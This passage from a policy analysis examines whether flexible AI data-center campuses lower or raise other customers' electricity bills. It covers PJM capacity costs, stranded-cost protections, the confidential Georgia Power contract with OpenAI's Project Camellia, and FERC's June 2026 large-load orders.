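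EconoTimes reported that OpenAI promised to cover its own campuses' costs. That could mean only the costs the campuses add, or it could also include a share of the existing grid's costs. Paying only the added costs would protect other customers from an increase but wouldn't lower their bills. OpenAI's argument about spreading fixed costs holds only if its campuses also pay a share of the existing grid's costs.

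In the example, if the campus gets a discount of more than $37 million for being flexible, other customers pay more than they did before it came. But even with a $50 million discount, they pay $24 million less than they would with a firm campus. The utility could then truthfully say that flexibility had saved them money, although their bills had gone up. Any claim about savings, including the $15 a month that OpenAI cites for Georgia, depends on what the utility compares the bills with.

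### What happened to prices through 2024

The best evidence for the effect of steady demand comes from Berkeley Lab. *Factors influencing recent trends in retail electricity prices in the United States* (Wiser, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues, 2025) found that growth in a state's electricity use through 2024 tended to reduce its average retail price. That relationship was among the most stable in the paper's statistical analysis. According to the American Public Power Association, inflation-adjusted prices fell from 2019 to 2024 in the states where electricity use grew fastest and generally rose in states where it shrank.

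In its December 2025 filing to FERC, OpenAI quoted this finding and made the stronger claim that data centers "already result in lower prices in many areas where they operate". Wiser and colleagues' result covers all growth in electricity use, whether from data centers, factories or new homes. The filing's footnote for the stronger claim cites a different Berkeley Lab report, which estimates how much electricity data centers use.

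An average price can also fall without anyone's bill getting smaller. When the flexible campus in the example covers its added costs, it pays about $43 per MWh and everyone else still pays $50. The average across all customers drops to $48.15 only because the mix of customers has changed.

The bigger problem is that the next few years will probably differ from 2019–2024, when many utilities had spare capacity and demand growth in most states was modest. PJM now expects its summer peak to grow 17 percent, from 156 GW in 2026 to 183 GW in 2030. Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market*, a report for New Jersey's utility regulator, warn that constraints outside the market are also slowing new supply. Once spare capacity runs out, each new campus needs new equipment at today's prices.

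The Berkeley Lab researchers similarly wrote in 2025 that the long-run effect of sustained growth "remains unclear" and that sudden growth can raise prices significantly in the near term, Utility Dive reported. *Impact of Data Center Load Growth on Retail Electricity Prices* (Wiser, 2025), a presentation specifically about data centers, is subtitled "It could go either way", which seems a fairer summary of the evidence than OpenAI's.

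### Capacity costs in PJM

In a capacity market, a campus can raise other people's bills even if it pays for all the capacity it uses. Most buyers in a PJM auction pay the same price per megawatt, so extra demand that raises the price raises it for everyone. Suppose buyers need 130,000 MW and new data centers push the price up by $10 per megawatt-day. The total cost rises by

130,000 MW × $10 × 365 days = $475 million a year.

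A 1,000 MW campus would pay less than 1 percent of that increase. Other customers would pay most of the rest, and much of the money would go to the owners of existing power plants.

PJM's market monitor estimates that data centers added $6.3 billion to the cost of the latest capacity auction, held in July 2026, or 38 percent of the $16.4 billion total, according to Utility Dive. Over the last four auctions, it estimates that they added $29.4 billion out of $63.6 billion. Customers haven't paid all of this yet, since PJM buys capacity in advance and the July auction was for the year starting June 2028.

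The monitor also estimated that existing and forecast data centers added $10.48 per MWh to the wholesale cost of power through the capacity market from January to July 2026, Utility Dive reported. That was 9 percent of the total cost. If suppliers passed it on evenly, a household using 1,000 kWh a month would pay about $10 more a month. The estimate leaves out any effect on energy prices or transmission costs. But data centers are not the only reason for higher bills. Wholesale costs rose by about $37 per MWh from the same months of 2025, so even if the whole $10.48 were new, it would account for less than a third of the increase.

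Utility Dive reported that the monitor attributed $6.5 billion of capacity costs in the December 2025 auction to data centers. Of that, $6.2 billion was for data centers that had not been built but could be running by the 2027/28 delivery year.

High capacity prices are supposed to encourage companies to build power plants, which should bring prices back down. If permits, equipment shortages or slow grid connections prevent that, customers pay the higher price without getting much new supply. Flexibility could help in the meantime, because a data center can agree to cut its demand faster than anyone can build a plant. But when an auction falls as far short as July's did, it normally clears at its maximum price. Another 300 MW of flexibility from one campus would have made the grid more reliable but probably wouldn't have lowered the price, which would take thousands of megawatts.

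### Lower costs, and sometimes higher emissions

In *Flexible Data Centers and the Grid*, MIT researchers Knittel, Senga and Wang (2025) examined how much flexibility could save across whole regions. They used GenX, a computer model of the power system, to simulate a year of operation in Texas, the Mid-Atlantic and the West, three regions that, according to one projection, will host 82 percent of US data centers by 2030. In every scenario, costs were lower when data centers moved some of their electricity use away from the busiest hours.

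The journal *iScience* published a version of the study in June 2026. Dizikes reports that flexible data centers reduced costs by up to 5 percent in Texas, 4 percent in the Mid-Atlantic and 2 percent in the West, compared with inflexible ones. Knittel told Dizikes that 3 percent is a lot when the total is $100 billion.

These percentages compare flexible data centers with the same data centers running inflexibly, so they don't show that data centers lower bills overall. Dizikes explains that about 60 percent of grid expenses are fixed, so selling more electricity can reduce the average cost per unit. But this might happen only if data centers raise average demand faster than peak demand.

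The study also assumes much more flexibility than OpenAI has offered. The savings required data centers to move more than 20 percent of their electricity use to other hours, and sometimes closer to 50 percent. In the model, they often did this by shifting work from the early morning and early evening to midday, when solar power is plentiful. A campus that cuts 300 MW for 50 hours a year moves about 0.2 percent of its electricity use. Emergency cuts may still let a utility avoid building a power plant, but they can't save much on fuel or make much use of midday solar. OpenAI didn't mention this difference when it cited the working paper to FERC.

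In Texas, which has a lot of wind power, data center flexibility could reduce carbon dioxide emissions by 40 percent, because data centers could use more electricity when the wind was blowing. In the Mid-Atlantic, it raised emissions by 3 percent, because data centers moved some of their use to hours when solar and wind output was falling, which allowed a coal plant to keep running. More generally, flexibility adds to electricity use when demand is otherwise low, which helps any plant that runs best at a steady level, whether or not it is clean. Knittel and colleagues find that flexibility is more likely to reduce emissions where renewables already supply a larger share of the power.

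Data center growth had a larger effect than flexibility in the Mid-Atlantic. Compared with no growth, the growth the model assumed for 2030 raised emissions by 20 percent there, 24 percent in the West and 58 percent in Texas.

Knittel doubts that companies would shift this much work on their own, because each would worry about falling behind competitors. He suggests connecting data centers sooner if they agree to be flexible, and thinks companies would accept slowing their computing for a few hours a day if it let them connect a year earlier.

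### Campuses that close early or never open

All the savings in the bill example assume that the campus stays. Suppose it closes after five years. If the utility depreciates its equipment over 40 years, customers still owe seven-eighths of the original cost. Ignoring the small decline in annual costs by then, the rate becomes

$1,300 million ÷ 20 million MWh = $65 per MWh.

With a firm campus, it would have been $70. Flexibility limits the increase because there is less equipment to pay for, but other customers still pay 30 percent more than before the campus came. Utilities use the term "stranded costs" for the cost of equipment that no longer has the customer it was built for.

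A minimum bill is the most direct protection. The campus agrees to pay for a set share of the power capacity it reserved, whether or not it uses any. If the $300 million of new costs comes to $25,000 per megawatt each month and the minimum is 80 percent, the campus owes at least $240 million a year. Other customers risk paying only the remaining $60 million, or $3 per MWh instead of $15.

Long contracts keep the minimum bill in force, but if a 15-year contract covers equipment with a 40-year life, more than 60 percent of the cost is still on the utility's books when the contract ends. By then the campus may have renewed, or another customer may want the capacity. A transmission line in a growing area is fairly easy to reuse, but a substation next to an empty building is not. The utility could recover the whole cost within the 15 years, but the campus would pay more each year.

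A contract is only useful if the company can pay. Developers often set up a separate subsidiary for each project. If the campus closes, that subsidiary may have little left besides the buildings, so utilities ask for collateral, such as cash, a bank's letter of credit or a guarantee from the parent company. In the example, a campus that closes after five years of a 15-year contract still owes $2.4 billion in minimum bills. Collateral worth two years of payments would cover only a fifth of that.

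Flexibility can complicate these terms. An operator that accepts non-firm service might reasonably ask for a lower minimum bill because the utility needs less equipment to serve its campus. But if the planners didn't trust the operator's promise to be flexible and built all the equipment anyway, a lower minimum bill leaves other customers with more of the risk.

OpenAI has accepted some of these ideas in principle. It was one of seven companies that signed the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* on 4 March 2026, according to Power Magazine's *Hyperscalers Sign White House Pledge to Fund Data Center Power, Grid Upgrades*. The companies promise to pay for the delivery upgrades their data centers require, including network upgrades, and to pay for power and infrastructure built for them "whether or not they actually use the electricity". The second promise is close to a minimum bill,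 but the companies negotiate the rates voluntarily with utilities and states, so the protection for other customers depends on each utility's written terms.

Contracts also can't help with a campus that never signs one. Planners have to forecast demand before all customers have committed, so speculative requests can inflate the forecast. In October 2025 the Maryland Office of People's Counsel (2025), which represents the state's residential customers, said utilities' requests implied 32 GW of new data center demand in PJM by 2028. At about $30 billion per gigawatt, building those data centers would cost almost $1 trillion in a single region. The office said that national investment in data centers fell far short of this.

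Utilities have since removed some of that demand from their forecasts. PJM had planned a special purchase of 6,800 MW to back up data center growth. With the lower forecasts, it could need as little as 630 MW, according to Jefferies bank analysts cited in *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026). If PJM had signed long contracts for the full 6,800 MW, customers could have ended up paying for several large power plants that nobody needed.

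Later in November, state ratepayer advocates and the market monitor asked PJM to delay its December capacity auction until it removed data centers from the forecast. They said going ahead could cost consumers billions of dollars unnecessarily (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*). Minimum bills wouldn't solve this problem, because the forecast raises the auction price before the data centers open.

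### Dividing the cost of shared lines

Even when a campus opens and stays, the rules for dividing shared costs can shift costs onto other customers. Some rules charge each customer according to its share of demand in the peak hour. Suppose a region's transmission lines cost $500 million a year, and a campus draws 1,000 MW of the region's 10,000 MW peak. The campus pays $50 million. If it cuts to 700 MW in that hour, its share falls to 7.2 percent and it pays $36 million. The lines still cost the same, so everyone else pays $14 million more.

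This is fair if the cut lets the utility avoid a new line that would have cost at least as much. If the lines already exist, the campus has only moved part of its bill to other customers. Telling the two cases apart requires good information about why the utility built each project. FERC has begun to ask for more transparency about these costs.

CSIS makes the broader objection that cost allocation policies assume that utilities will overbuild, and they only settle who pays. But if planners don't trust a campus to cut its demand, the utility will still build the equipment and someone will have to pay for it.

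### Whether utilities want to build less

An investor-owned utility loses its return on any equipment that flexibility makes unnecessary. In the earlier example of $1 billion of lines and substations, customers pay about $95 million in the first year, close to the $100 million that flexibility saves in the bill example. If lenders provide half the money at 4 percent and shareholders provide the other half at a 10 percent return, shareholders earn $50 million of the $95 million. A flexible campus that makes this equipment unnecessary could therefore save customers about $95 million that year and reduce shareholders' profit by about $50 million. If the utility pays the campus for its flexibility instead of building the equipment, it can usually recover the payment from customers but earns no profit on it.

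In *Keep Data Centers On The Grid*, David Pomerantz (2026) of the Energy and Policy Institute, a watchdog group that often criticizes utilities, says he wants governments to connect data centers faster if the data centers operate and pay in ways that benefit all customers. He argues that utilities will oppose any reforms that threaten their profits, and he expects them to resist this proposal at least as much as developers do.

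Pomerantz still wants data centers on the grid and thinks they can lower rates under the right rules. Slow grid connections are pushing some companies to build their own gas plants, such as the 7.6 GW project Amazon is developing in West Texas. A campus with no grid connection doesn't add to the utility's costs, but it pays nothing toward the existing grid and usually pollutes more.

Utilities say that flexibility is good for them too. Indiana Michigan Power's Williamson told E&E News that its demand response agreement with Google would let the utility avoid investing in new generation, and that this was "in our interest and in theirs". His position makes business sense, because a utility earns nothing from a data center that it can't yet serve. If flexibility lets the data center connect sooner, the utility gets a large customer now and may still build the line it needs later.

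Utilities therefore have more reason to accept flexibility as a temporary measure than as a permanent replacement for equipment, although permanent flexibility saves other customers the most. Regulators can reduce this conflict by letting the utility keep part of the saving, as some states already do with energy efficiency programs. If the utility kept $20 million of a $100 million saving, it would have some reason to look for alternatives to building, and customers would still get the other $80 million.

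Outsiders can't easily check how utilities are handling this, because utilities often keep the important terms secret. Pomerantz reports that Alabama Power removed every key term and number from the public versions of its data center contracts. The utility also proposed that future contracts take effect automatically if regulators don't reject them within 45 days. In Indiana, the public filings omit how much power Google will cut, for how long, and what it will receive in return. Without those numbers, other customers can't tell whether the discount is smaller than the saving.

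## The Georgia Power contract

In its November post, OpenAI presents Project Camellia as the model for the rest of the program. OpenAI plans to build the $20 billion campus in an industrial park in Effingham County, near Savannah. Georgia Power will supply about 3,200 MW in phases between 2028 and 2032, according to OpenAI's *Building AI infrastructure with the Effingham County community* (2026). That is roughly the output of three nuclear reactors and would make the campus the largest single user of electricity in Georgia.

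Georgia Power (2026) announced the deal on 22 July. Under the 25-year agreement, the company can reduce the power it delivers to the campus by up to 1,000 MW when demand is high. Georgia Power calls this one of the largest demand response commitments from a single site in the country. If the full cut is made while the campus is running at full power, the campus will still need about 2,200 MW, or the output of two of those three reactors.

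### What the public can see

The companies' July announcements and the August filings disclose only part of the deal:

| Term | Public | Confidential |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 3,210 MW | Size of each phase |
| Length | 25 years | Renewal and exit terms |
| Cut in demand | Up to 1,000 MW | Any guaranteed minimum |
| Use of the cut | "During certain times" | Hours a year, notice, length of each cut |
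| Enforcement | Georgia Power can reduce delivery | Method, measurement, penalties |
| Price | OpenAI pays the full cost of serving the campus | Rate, minimum bill, any discount for flexibility |
| Security | "Financial assurances" | Type and amount |

Mark Woodall of the Sierra Club told regulators that Georgia Power had redacted the entire 100-page contract, according to The Current's *The Tide* (2026). In *Executed Large Load Contract Filing*, Haswell (2026) submitted the signed version for Georgia Power as a trade secret "in its entirety", citing a nondisclosure agreement and competitive information.

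Georgia Power has a plausible reason to hide the price, since it negotiates with other data centers that would want the same discount. The reason for keeping the number of hours or the notice period secret is less clear. Other utilities would need those terms to copy the model, and nobody outside the deal can tell how much the 1,000 MW is worth without them.

The contract may simply cap the campus's power draw at 2,210 MW during a call. In that case, a campus using half its connection would draw about 1,600 MW and wouldn't have to cut anything. At 80 percent use, it would have to cut only about 360 MW.

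The companies also give different accounts of who controls the cuts. Georgia Power says it will be able to reduce delivery, while OpenAI says the campus is designed to reduce its own consumption before residents are affected. Both could be true if the campus's software makes the ordinary cuts and the utility has a breaker as a backup, but neither company has said so. OpenAI has promised an annual public audit of its commitments by an independent firm, and the audit could report how the campus responded to each call for a cut.

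### Six weeks of review

Georgia's utility regulator, the Public Service Commission (PSC), adopted special rules in 2025 for new customers of 100 MW or more. Georgia Power must show each contract to the commission's staff at least 30 days before signing it. If the staff don't object in that time, the contract counts as approved. If they do, it still counts as approved unless the five elected commissioners act within another 30 days, according to The Current's *State regulator reviews OpenAI Georgia Power contract* (2026). Even a contract for 3,210 MW can therefore take effect without a vote.

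Georgia Power filed the OpenAI contract on 15 July. On 13 August, the day before the deadline, the commission's director of utilities, Tom Bond, said his staff would object "unless the company agrees to certain changes". It would have been the first objection under the 2025 rules, according to *Georgia Power deal to serve $20B OpenAI data center* (Kann, 2026). Later that day, Georgia Power agreed to treat 27 July as the filing date, which gave the staff until 26 August to object.

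Two commissioners, Peter Hubbard and Alicia Johnson, didn't want to leave the decision to staff. Hubbard asked staff to object until the contract had enough financial protection. Three environmental groups, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), the Sierra Club and the Southern Alliance for Clean Energy (SACE), made a similar request in a joint letter. NRDC (2026) and its partners also proposed requiring a vote on contracts above some threshold, such as 500 MW or $1 billion of investment.

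On 26 August, about an hour before the deadline, the staff and Georgia Power filed a joint statement in which the staff did not object. The contract was the seventh to pass under the rules, according to *Georgia Power deal to power OpenAI data center is approved* (Kann and Swartz, 2026).

Georgia Power seems to have made some concessions because the staff planned to object. In the joint statement, published by the Georgia Public Service Commission (2026), the company made new promises about early termination and future rates. It also agreed to tell the commission within 15 days if a large customer gives notice that it's leaving, and to report publicly twice a year on its large data center customers. It will publish a summary of each future contract when it files the contract, and it promised a summary of the OpenAI contract within ten days. The statement doesn't specify which terms a summary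 must include.

Johnson supported the final agreement. Winckler reports in *Georgia PSC Approves Secret OpenAI Contract* that the Sierra Club's Hannah Baker called the agreement a step toward protecting ratepayers but "not enough", and said commissioners must have a say in future contracts.

### If OpenAI leaves early

Under the 2025 rules, a large customer pays the higher of its normal rate or a minimum bill. A customer that leaves early owes the minimum bill for the rest of its contract, according to the commission order that NRDC quotes. But Hubbard has said that loopholes in the rules let a company pay for only four years instead of 15. If the minimum bill were $250,000 per megawatt a year, a 3,210 MW customer would owe about $12 billion over 15 years, compared with $3.2 billion over four. The exit terms are confidential, so it is unclear whether Hubbard's concern applies to OpenAI.

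Bond said the staff wanted to know whether they had the tools to protect customers if a data center, or a group of them, left. The main new tool is Georgia Power's promise about any shortfall in revenue after an early exit. It won't try to recover that shortfall from customers below 100 MW, which includes all households and most businesses. In simplified form, the joint statement defines it as

shortfall = forecast cost of serving all large data centers − their total revenue − termination payments − mitigation − net benefits.

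Mitigation includes selling the spare capacity, finding replacement customers and closing other power plants. Suppose serving all the data centers costs a forecast $30 billion over their initial contracts, and one customer's exit reduces Georgia Power's revenue from them to $25 billion. If the departing customer pays $2 billion and Georgia Power resells capacity for $1 billion, $2 billion remains uncovered. Georgia Power has promised not to ask smaller customers for that money. The commission can decide whether to charge it to other large customers, and if nobody pays, shareholders bear the loss.

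This is a real protection, but it has several gaps:

- Georgia Power can subtract "net benefits", which the statement doesn't define. Termination payments bring in money, but a benefit that customers have already received does not. If Georgia Power subtracted $1 billion of past bill savings in this example, its promise would cover only half of the remaining $2 billion.
- The calculation uses forecast costs. If the power plants cost more than Georgia Power expected, the overrun appears to fall outside the definition, although the rules are meant to protect smaller customers from any of the cost.
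- The promise covers only the initial term of each contract. If that is the full 25 years for OpenAI, equipment with a 40-year life will still have three-eighths of its cost on the books at the end.
- Either side can propose changes if a new law materially harms the agreement.

The contract's length is one of its better features. NRDC and its partners asked for a term of at least 20 years, and many utilities require about 15.

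Collateral is also important, especially because OpenAI said in July that it still had significant work to do on the project's financing. NRDC cites a Virginia rule that requires Dominion's large customers to post $1.5 million per megawatt, with a reduction of up to 70 percent for good credit. The same rule would require between $1.4 billion and $4.8 billion for a campus the size of Project Camellia. The amount of OpenAI's collateral is secret. NRDC and its partners want the collateral in cash or letters of credit, because complicated financing can make a parent company's guarantee less reliable.

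Liz Coyle, who directs the consumer group Georgia Watch, told Kann and Swartz that the deal appears to have some benefits, but that those benefits rest on "theoretical assumptions". She said the joint statement is full of "ifs" that could still let costs shift to other ratepayers. SACE's research director, Maggie Shober, said the statement doesn't explain how Georgia Power calculates the cost of serving data centers, or what happens if one leaves and the utility can't find other customers for the power.

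Georgia Power's chief executive, Kim Greene, responded to the broader criticism by saying that "data centers are paying more so families and small businesses can pay less". OpenAI said the approval lets the project proceed while protecting Georgia families and businesses. Commission staff agree that the terms are sufficient. Their judgment deserves some weight because they have read the contract and its outside critics have not.

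Georgia Conservation Voters, a clean energy and consumer group, thought the deal might be at the "cutting edge" of data center regulation, but only if the commission enforces it in 2028, according to The Current's *PSC boosts safeguards in Georgia Power's massive contract with OpenAI* (2026). Fitz Johnson, a Republican former commissioner, considers the existing protections strong but also told The Current that they depend on enforcement.

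### $950 million a year and $15 a month

OpenAI's November post cites Georgia Power's projection that customers will save about $950 million a year from 2029. Newsroom America reports that this figure covers the utility's whole portfolio of large customers and expected growth, not just Project Camellia. According to tEDmag, the projected savings total $2.847 billion for 2029 through 2031 and come from projected revenue, not from the campus cutting its demand.

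The household saving is at least $15 a month for a typical customer who uses 1,000 kWh. Georgia Power's Matthew Kent said the annual amount had risen from $102 to $180 "thanks to this contract with OpenAI", according to 95.5 WSB's *Georgia Power says OpenAI deal could save customers about $15 a month* (2026). But Georgia Power had already promised $8.50 of the $15 in December 2025, when it committed to at least $556 million a year in benefits, as Discover Walker's *Georgia PSC Approves Georgia Power Expansion Plan Amid Focus on Customer Costs* reported. The contract therefore accounts for at most the other $6.50.

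The $6.50 depends on other large-load contracts as well as OpenAI's. Under the joint statement, the increase applies only if the commission approves enough of these contracts, including future ones, to cover the 9,885 MW of power plants it has already authorized, about three times the size of OpenAI's contract. Georgia Power will deliver OpenAI's power in phases until 2032, so the campus may not be at full size in any of the three years the promise covers.

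The promise is "downward pressure" on base rates, the part of the bill that pays for plants, lines and general operations. Kann and Swartz explain that a typical household's base rates will be $15 a month lower than they would otherwise be. If Georgia Power would otherwise have needed a $20 increase in 2029, the household would pay $5 more. Fuel and storm costs could raise the bill further.

The method Georgia Power must use to deliver this is better than the vague wording suggests. In its 2028 rate case, the company must assume a minimum amount of revenue from large customers, which reduces what it can ask other customers to pay. If the data centers then bring in less, the company should bear the difference for those three years, unless regulators let it recover the money another way. The commission can check whether the forecast includes the minimum, though a household can't check the saving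 on its own bill.

The joint statement doesn't explain how the $15 accounts for the cost of new power plants. NRDC and its partners say that Georgia Power's usual method for dividing costs, called 12 CP, could assign about half the cost of new generation to households. The method is based on each customer group's share of demand in the busiest hour of each month. If revenue from data centers lowers a household's bill by $15, but the household's share of the new plants adds $10, the net saving is $5. However, an earlier agreement requires Georgia Power to allocate "significant costs" of the new capacity to large customers, according to Mondaq's *Georgia Public Service Commission approves Georgia Power's major generation expansion*.

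Flexibility could also shift more of these costs to other customers. If the campus cut its demand from 3,000 to 2,000 MW for twelve hours a year, the peak hour of each month, its measured share would fall by almost a third. The contract may prevent this with a separate price or a high enough minimum bill, but those terms are confidential too.

### 700,000 homes

OpenAI compares the 1,000 MW cut to the average demand of roughly 700,000 households. The arithmetic is correct and works out to 1.43 kilowatts (kW) per home, or a little over 1,000 kWh a month. Georgia Power will want the cut when homes are using much more than average, however. If each home draws 4 kW on a very hot afternoon or a freezing morning, the cut equals the demand of 250,000 homes.

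Geman shortens the comparison to the power use of roughly 700,000 homes, which makes it sound as if the campus could keep that many homes running through a heat wave. The figure also holds only if the campus is drawing enough power to cut its use by the full 1,000 MW, which may not be the case in the early phases.

### Whether Georgia Power will build less

The public statements about the contract don't show whether Georgia Power counted the 1,000 MW in its resource plan and decided to build less, which is the most important question for other customers.

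No regional grid operator covers Georgia, so the credit for the cut depends on Georgia Power's own planning. The company says the cut will let it "invest in fewer new generation resources to serve future growth", but it didn't specify in its announcement how many megawatts of new generation it will avoid or name a plant it no longer needs. With the 80 percent credit and 15 percent reserve margin from the earlier planning example, a 1,000 MW cut would replace 920 MW of capacity if planners trusted it.

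The timing gives some reason for doubt. In December 2025, seven months before Georgia Power filed the contract, the commission voted 5–0 to let the company add 9,885 MW, mostly for data centers and other large customers, according to T&D World's *Georgia PSC approves stipulated agreement for new power generation capacity*. In February 2026 the commission refused to reconsider, AJC's *Georgia regulators won’t revisit approval of new power plants for data centers* (2026) reported.

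Georgia Power could have been negotiating with OpenAI by then and already have allowed for a flexible campus in its forecast. In *Georgia PSC approves plan to deliver savings for electric customers* (2025), the company describes its forecast as "risk-adjusted" and says it includes only the most credible projects. But that adjustment accounts for whether a customer will show up, not how much power the customer will need at the peak.

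The joint statement doesn't mention the 1,000 MW. It treats the 9,885 MW as capacity Georgia Power still needs customers for, since the extra savings depend on signing enough contracts to cover it. If planners trust the campus to drop to 2,210 MW at the peak, the same plants have room for roughly another 1,000 MW of data centers. Flexibility would then help Georgia Power sell the capacity it is already adding, and would reduce construction only later, if at all. This fits the company's wording about "future growth".

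Georgia Power has asked to procure another 2,000 to 6,000 MW of capacity by the end of 2033, according to BriefGlance's *Georgia Power Seeks 2-6 GW Capacity Amidst Rapid Load Growth*. A 920 MW reduction would be almost half of the low end of that range. A planner who trusted OpenAI to make that cut should therefore be able to show a clear difference in how much capacity is needed, but BriefGlance's summary doesn't mention one.

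That summary gives Georgia Power's commitments as 32 large customers and about 15,600 MW. In its report to the Georgia Public Service Commission for the end of March, Georgia Power listed 31 projects and 12,400 MW. The difference of one customer and 3,200 MW matches Project Camellia. If Project Camellia accounts for the difference, Georgia Power counts the campus at full size in its list of commitments, although it might still subtract the cut when it calculates how much capacity to buy.

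Georgia Power may also add two combined-cycle gas units, which use their exhaust heat to make more electricity, at Plant McIntosh in Rincon, in Effingham County itself. Local residents could comment at a public hearing in August, according to the Effingham Herald's *Friday Public Hearing to Address Data Center Power Plant Expansion*. The campus would need about 2,200 MW even after the cut, so the proposal doesn't prove that Georgia Power ignored the cut. To show that flexibility had reduced the expansion, Georgia Power would have to publish what it would have built, at McIntosh or elsewhere, for a campus that never cut its demand.

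## Federal orders and who may require flexibility

Georgia Power and OpenAI negotiated their 1,000 MW cut under state rules, and the contract didn't need federal approval. But a campus connected to the high-voltage grid also depends on transmission rules, which FERC oversees outside most of Texas. The Federal Power Act leaves retail sales, power plants and local distribution to the states. A compute campus is a retail customer that draws power from the interstate transmission system, so both the states and the federal government have a claim to regulate it.

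### The Energy Department's proposal

On 23 October 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright sent FERC a proposal on connecting large loads (docket RM26-4). It was an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, an early step in which an agency collects comments on ideas before it drafts a rule. The secretary can propose rules to FERC, but FERC's commissioners decide whether to adopt them.

The law firm McGuireWoods counts 14 principles in the Energy Department's proposal. The broadest is that FERC should standardize the procedures and agreements for connecting large loads, as it did for generators two decades ago. The department suggested a 20 MW threshold for large loads, according to the law firm White & Case.

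The proposal offered a 60-day study to large loads that agree to curtailment, or that run their own generation at or near the same connection point, according to Enchanted Rock's *FERC Order Unlocks New Rules for AI-Driven Demand*. (Enchanted Rock sells on-site generators, so it would benefit from such a rule.) A 60-day study would be much shorter than the 6 to 18 months that American Transmission Company expects for planning and studies. It wouldn't shorten construction unless it also found that the campus needed less equipment.

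The legal argument was more contentious than the timetable. According to White & Case, the department acknowledged that FERC had historically not regulated load connections, but argued that they are a critical part of open access to the transmission system. It also argued that federal terms for them wouldn't infringe on state authority over retail sales or the siting of power plants. State regulators objected. The docket drew more than 3,500 pages of comments, including four from OpenAI, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Orders Regional Grid Operators to Justify or Reform Tariff Provisions* (2026).

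### The June 2026 orders

FERC agreed in April 2026 that reform was urgent, but it didn't write the national rule the department wanted. On 18 June it issued separate "show cause" orders to the six grid operators under its authority: PJM, MISO, SPP, CAISO, NYISO in New York and ISO-NE in New England.

A show cause order starts a case about a tariff, the document that sets a grid operator's prices and terms of service. Under section 206 of the Federal Power Act, FERC preliminarily finds that the tariff appears unjust, unreasonable or unduly discriminatory. The grid operator must then defend the tariff or explain how to fix it. If FERC still finds the tariff unlawful, it can set the replacement terms. Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* notes that the June orders did not change any tariff on their own.

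FERC's chairman, Laura Swett, wrote that six orders would bring lasting reform "much more expeditiously" than a national rule, according to McGuireWoods. Her colleague David LaCerte said FERC would dictate solutions if the grid operators failed to address its concerns (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision*). But the orders don't cover regions without a grid operator, so Georgia Power didn't have to respond.

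In FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), which is the PJM version, the commissioners told PJM and its transmission owners to justify the lack of tariff provisions in four areas, or say how they would fix it:

- How utilities and PJM study requests to serve large loads, and what those loads must do once they are running. FERC suggested that a timely study would take 60 to 90 days.
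- What network upgrades for large loads cost, and how to keep those costs from shifting to other customers.
- Transmission services for flexible large loads.
- Terms for generators that serve a large load on the same site or nearby.

FERC suggested defining a large load as a new commercial or industrial customer with a peak demand of at least 50 MW at a single site, connected above 69 kV and not sharing a connection with a generator. FERC was already addressing shared connections in a separate PJM case.

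The flexible-load item builds on that case. In December 2025, FERC told PJM to create three transmission services for loads that share a site with a generator: an interim service for customers waiting for upgrades, a service that guarantees power up to an agreed number of megawatts, and a non-firm service. Customers who choose the non-firm service pay no charge for generation capacity, according to JD Supra's *FERC Directs PJM to Facilitate Faster Integration of Large Electric Loads*. In June, FERC asked whether PJM's tariff could be reasonable without services for flexible loads that don't share a site with a generator.

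This could help a campus like the ones OpenAI plans, if it can cut its computing or run on batteries but has no power plant next door. FERC limited the category to loads "willing and able" to restrict their use of the transmission system under certain conditions. A campus therefore has to volunteer and show that it can reduce its use of the system.

FERC also cited comments from the power company Constellation and others who said that engineers' studies leave out how large loads actually operate, including their willingness to accept curtailment. FERC was concerned that unclear study rules could lead to excessive and unnecessary upgrades. OpenAI made a similar point to FERC about outdated planning.

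A campus would usually get these services indirectly. The customer under PJM's tariff is normally the utility, which takes transmission service on the campus's behalf. If the utility pays less because the campus is flexible, the campus benefits only if its retail contract passes on the saving, and a state commission typically oversees that contract. (Some states let large customers buy transmission service separately.)

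FERC asked about a standard agreement under which a large load, such as a data center campus, pays the utility for upgrades made to serve it. Suppose the upgrades add $20 million a year to the utility's transmission costs, bringing the total to $500 million. If the campus pays the $20 million, the utility should collect only $480 million from everyone else. FERC wants a way to credit such payments so that the utility can't recover the same cost twice. The agreement could also protect other customers if the campus closed early.

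Consumer advocates from five states argued that the PJM order fails to address the main issue, which is how to allocate the cost of network upgrades, according to *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs* (Howland, 2026). If the existing rules spread an upgrade's cost across the region, publishing its price lets households see what they are paying for but doesn't reduce their share.

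The grid operators had 60 days to respond, until 17 August, but they could ask FERC to pause the case for up to 90 days while they drafted their own changes. FERC strongly encouraged them to file such changes under section 205 of the Federal Power Act, which requires an operator to show only that its own proposal is reasonable, not that it is the best option. A full pause would run until 15 November, and grid operators had filed proposals by 17 November, according to Howland (2026), in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*.

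PJM also had 30 days to report on how it would secure enough generation for existing and new large loads. FERC said any new rules should avoid disrupting existing commercial arrangements, so developers with signed agreements have some protection from changes.

### Where FERC drew the line

FERC claimed exclusive authority over how utilities and grid operators study transmission service for large loads. Its reasoning was that these studies determine which network upgrades a utility builds, and the cost of those upgrades goes into transmission rates, which FERC regulates.

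It left the states to decide the terms of retail sales to large loads, who may sell power to them, and the siting and construction of the projects. It also declined to decide how far its authority extends over other parts of the connection process.

Under this division, FERC can require engineers to study a campus at the power level it will draw in an emergency, but the promise to stay at that level will often be in a retail contract. If a state commission doesn't approve the contract or make sure the utility enforces it, engineers have little reason to rely on the promise.

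FERC has dealt with a similar overlap before. In 2016 the Supreme Court upheld its rules on payments to customers who offer demand response in wholesale markets, even though those customers buy their electricity at retail. FERC cited that case in its June order to support both its own authority over practices that directly affect wholesale rates and the states' authority over retail sales. However, the demand response customers had volunteered, and FERC's rules let states keep their retail customers out of the program. PJM's next proposal was not voluntary and did not let states exclude their retail customers.

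### PJM's plan to cut new loads first

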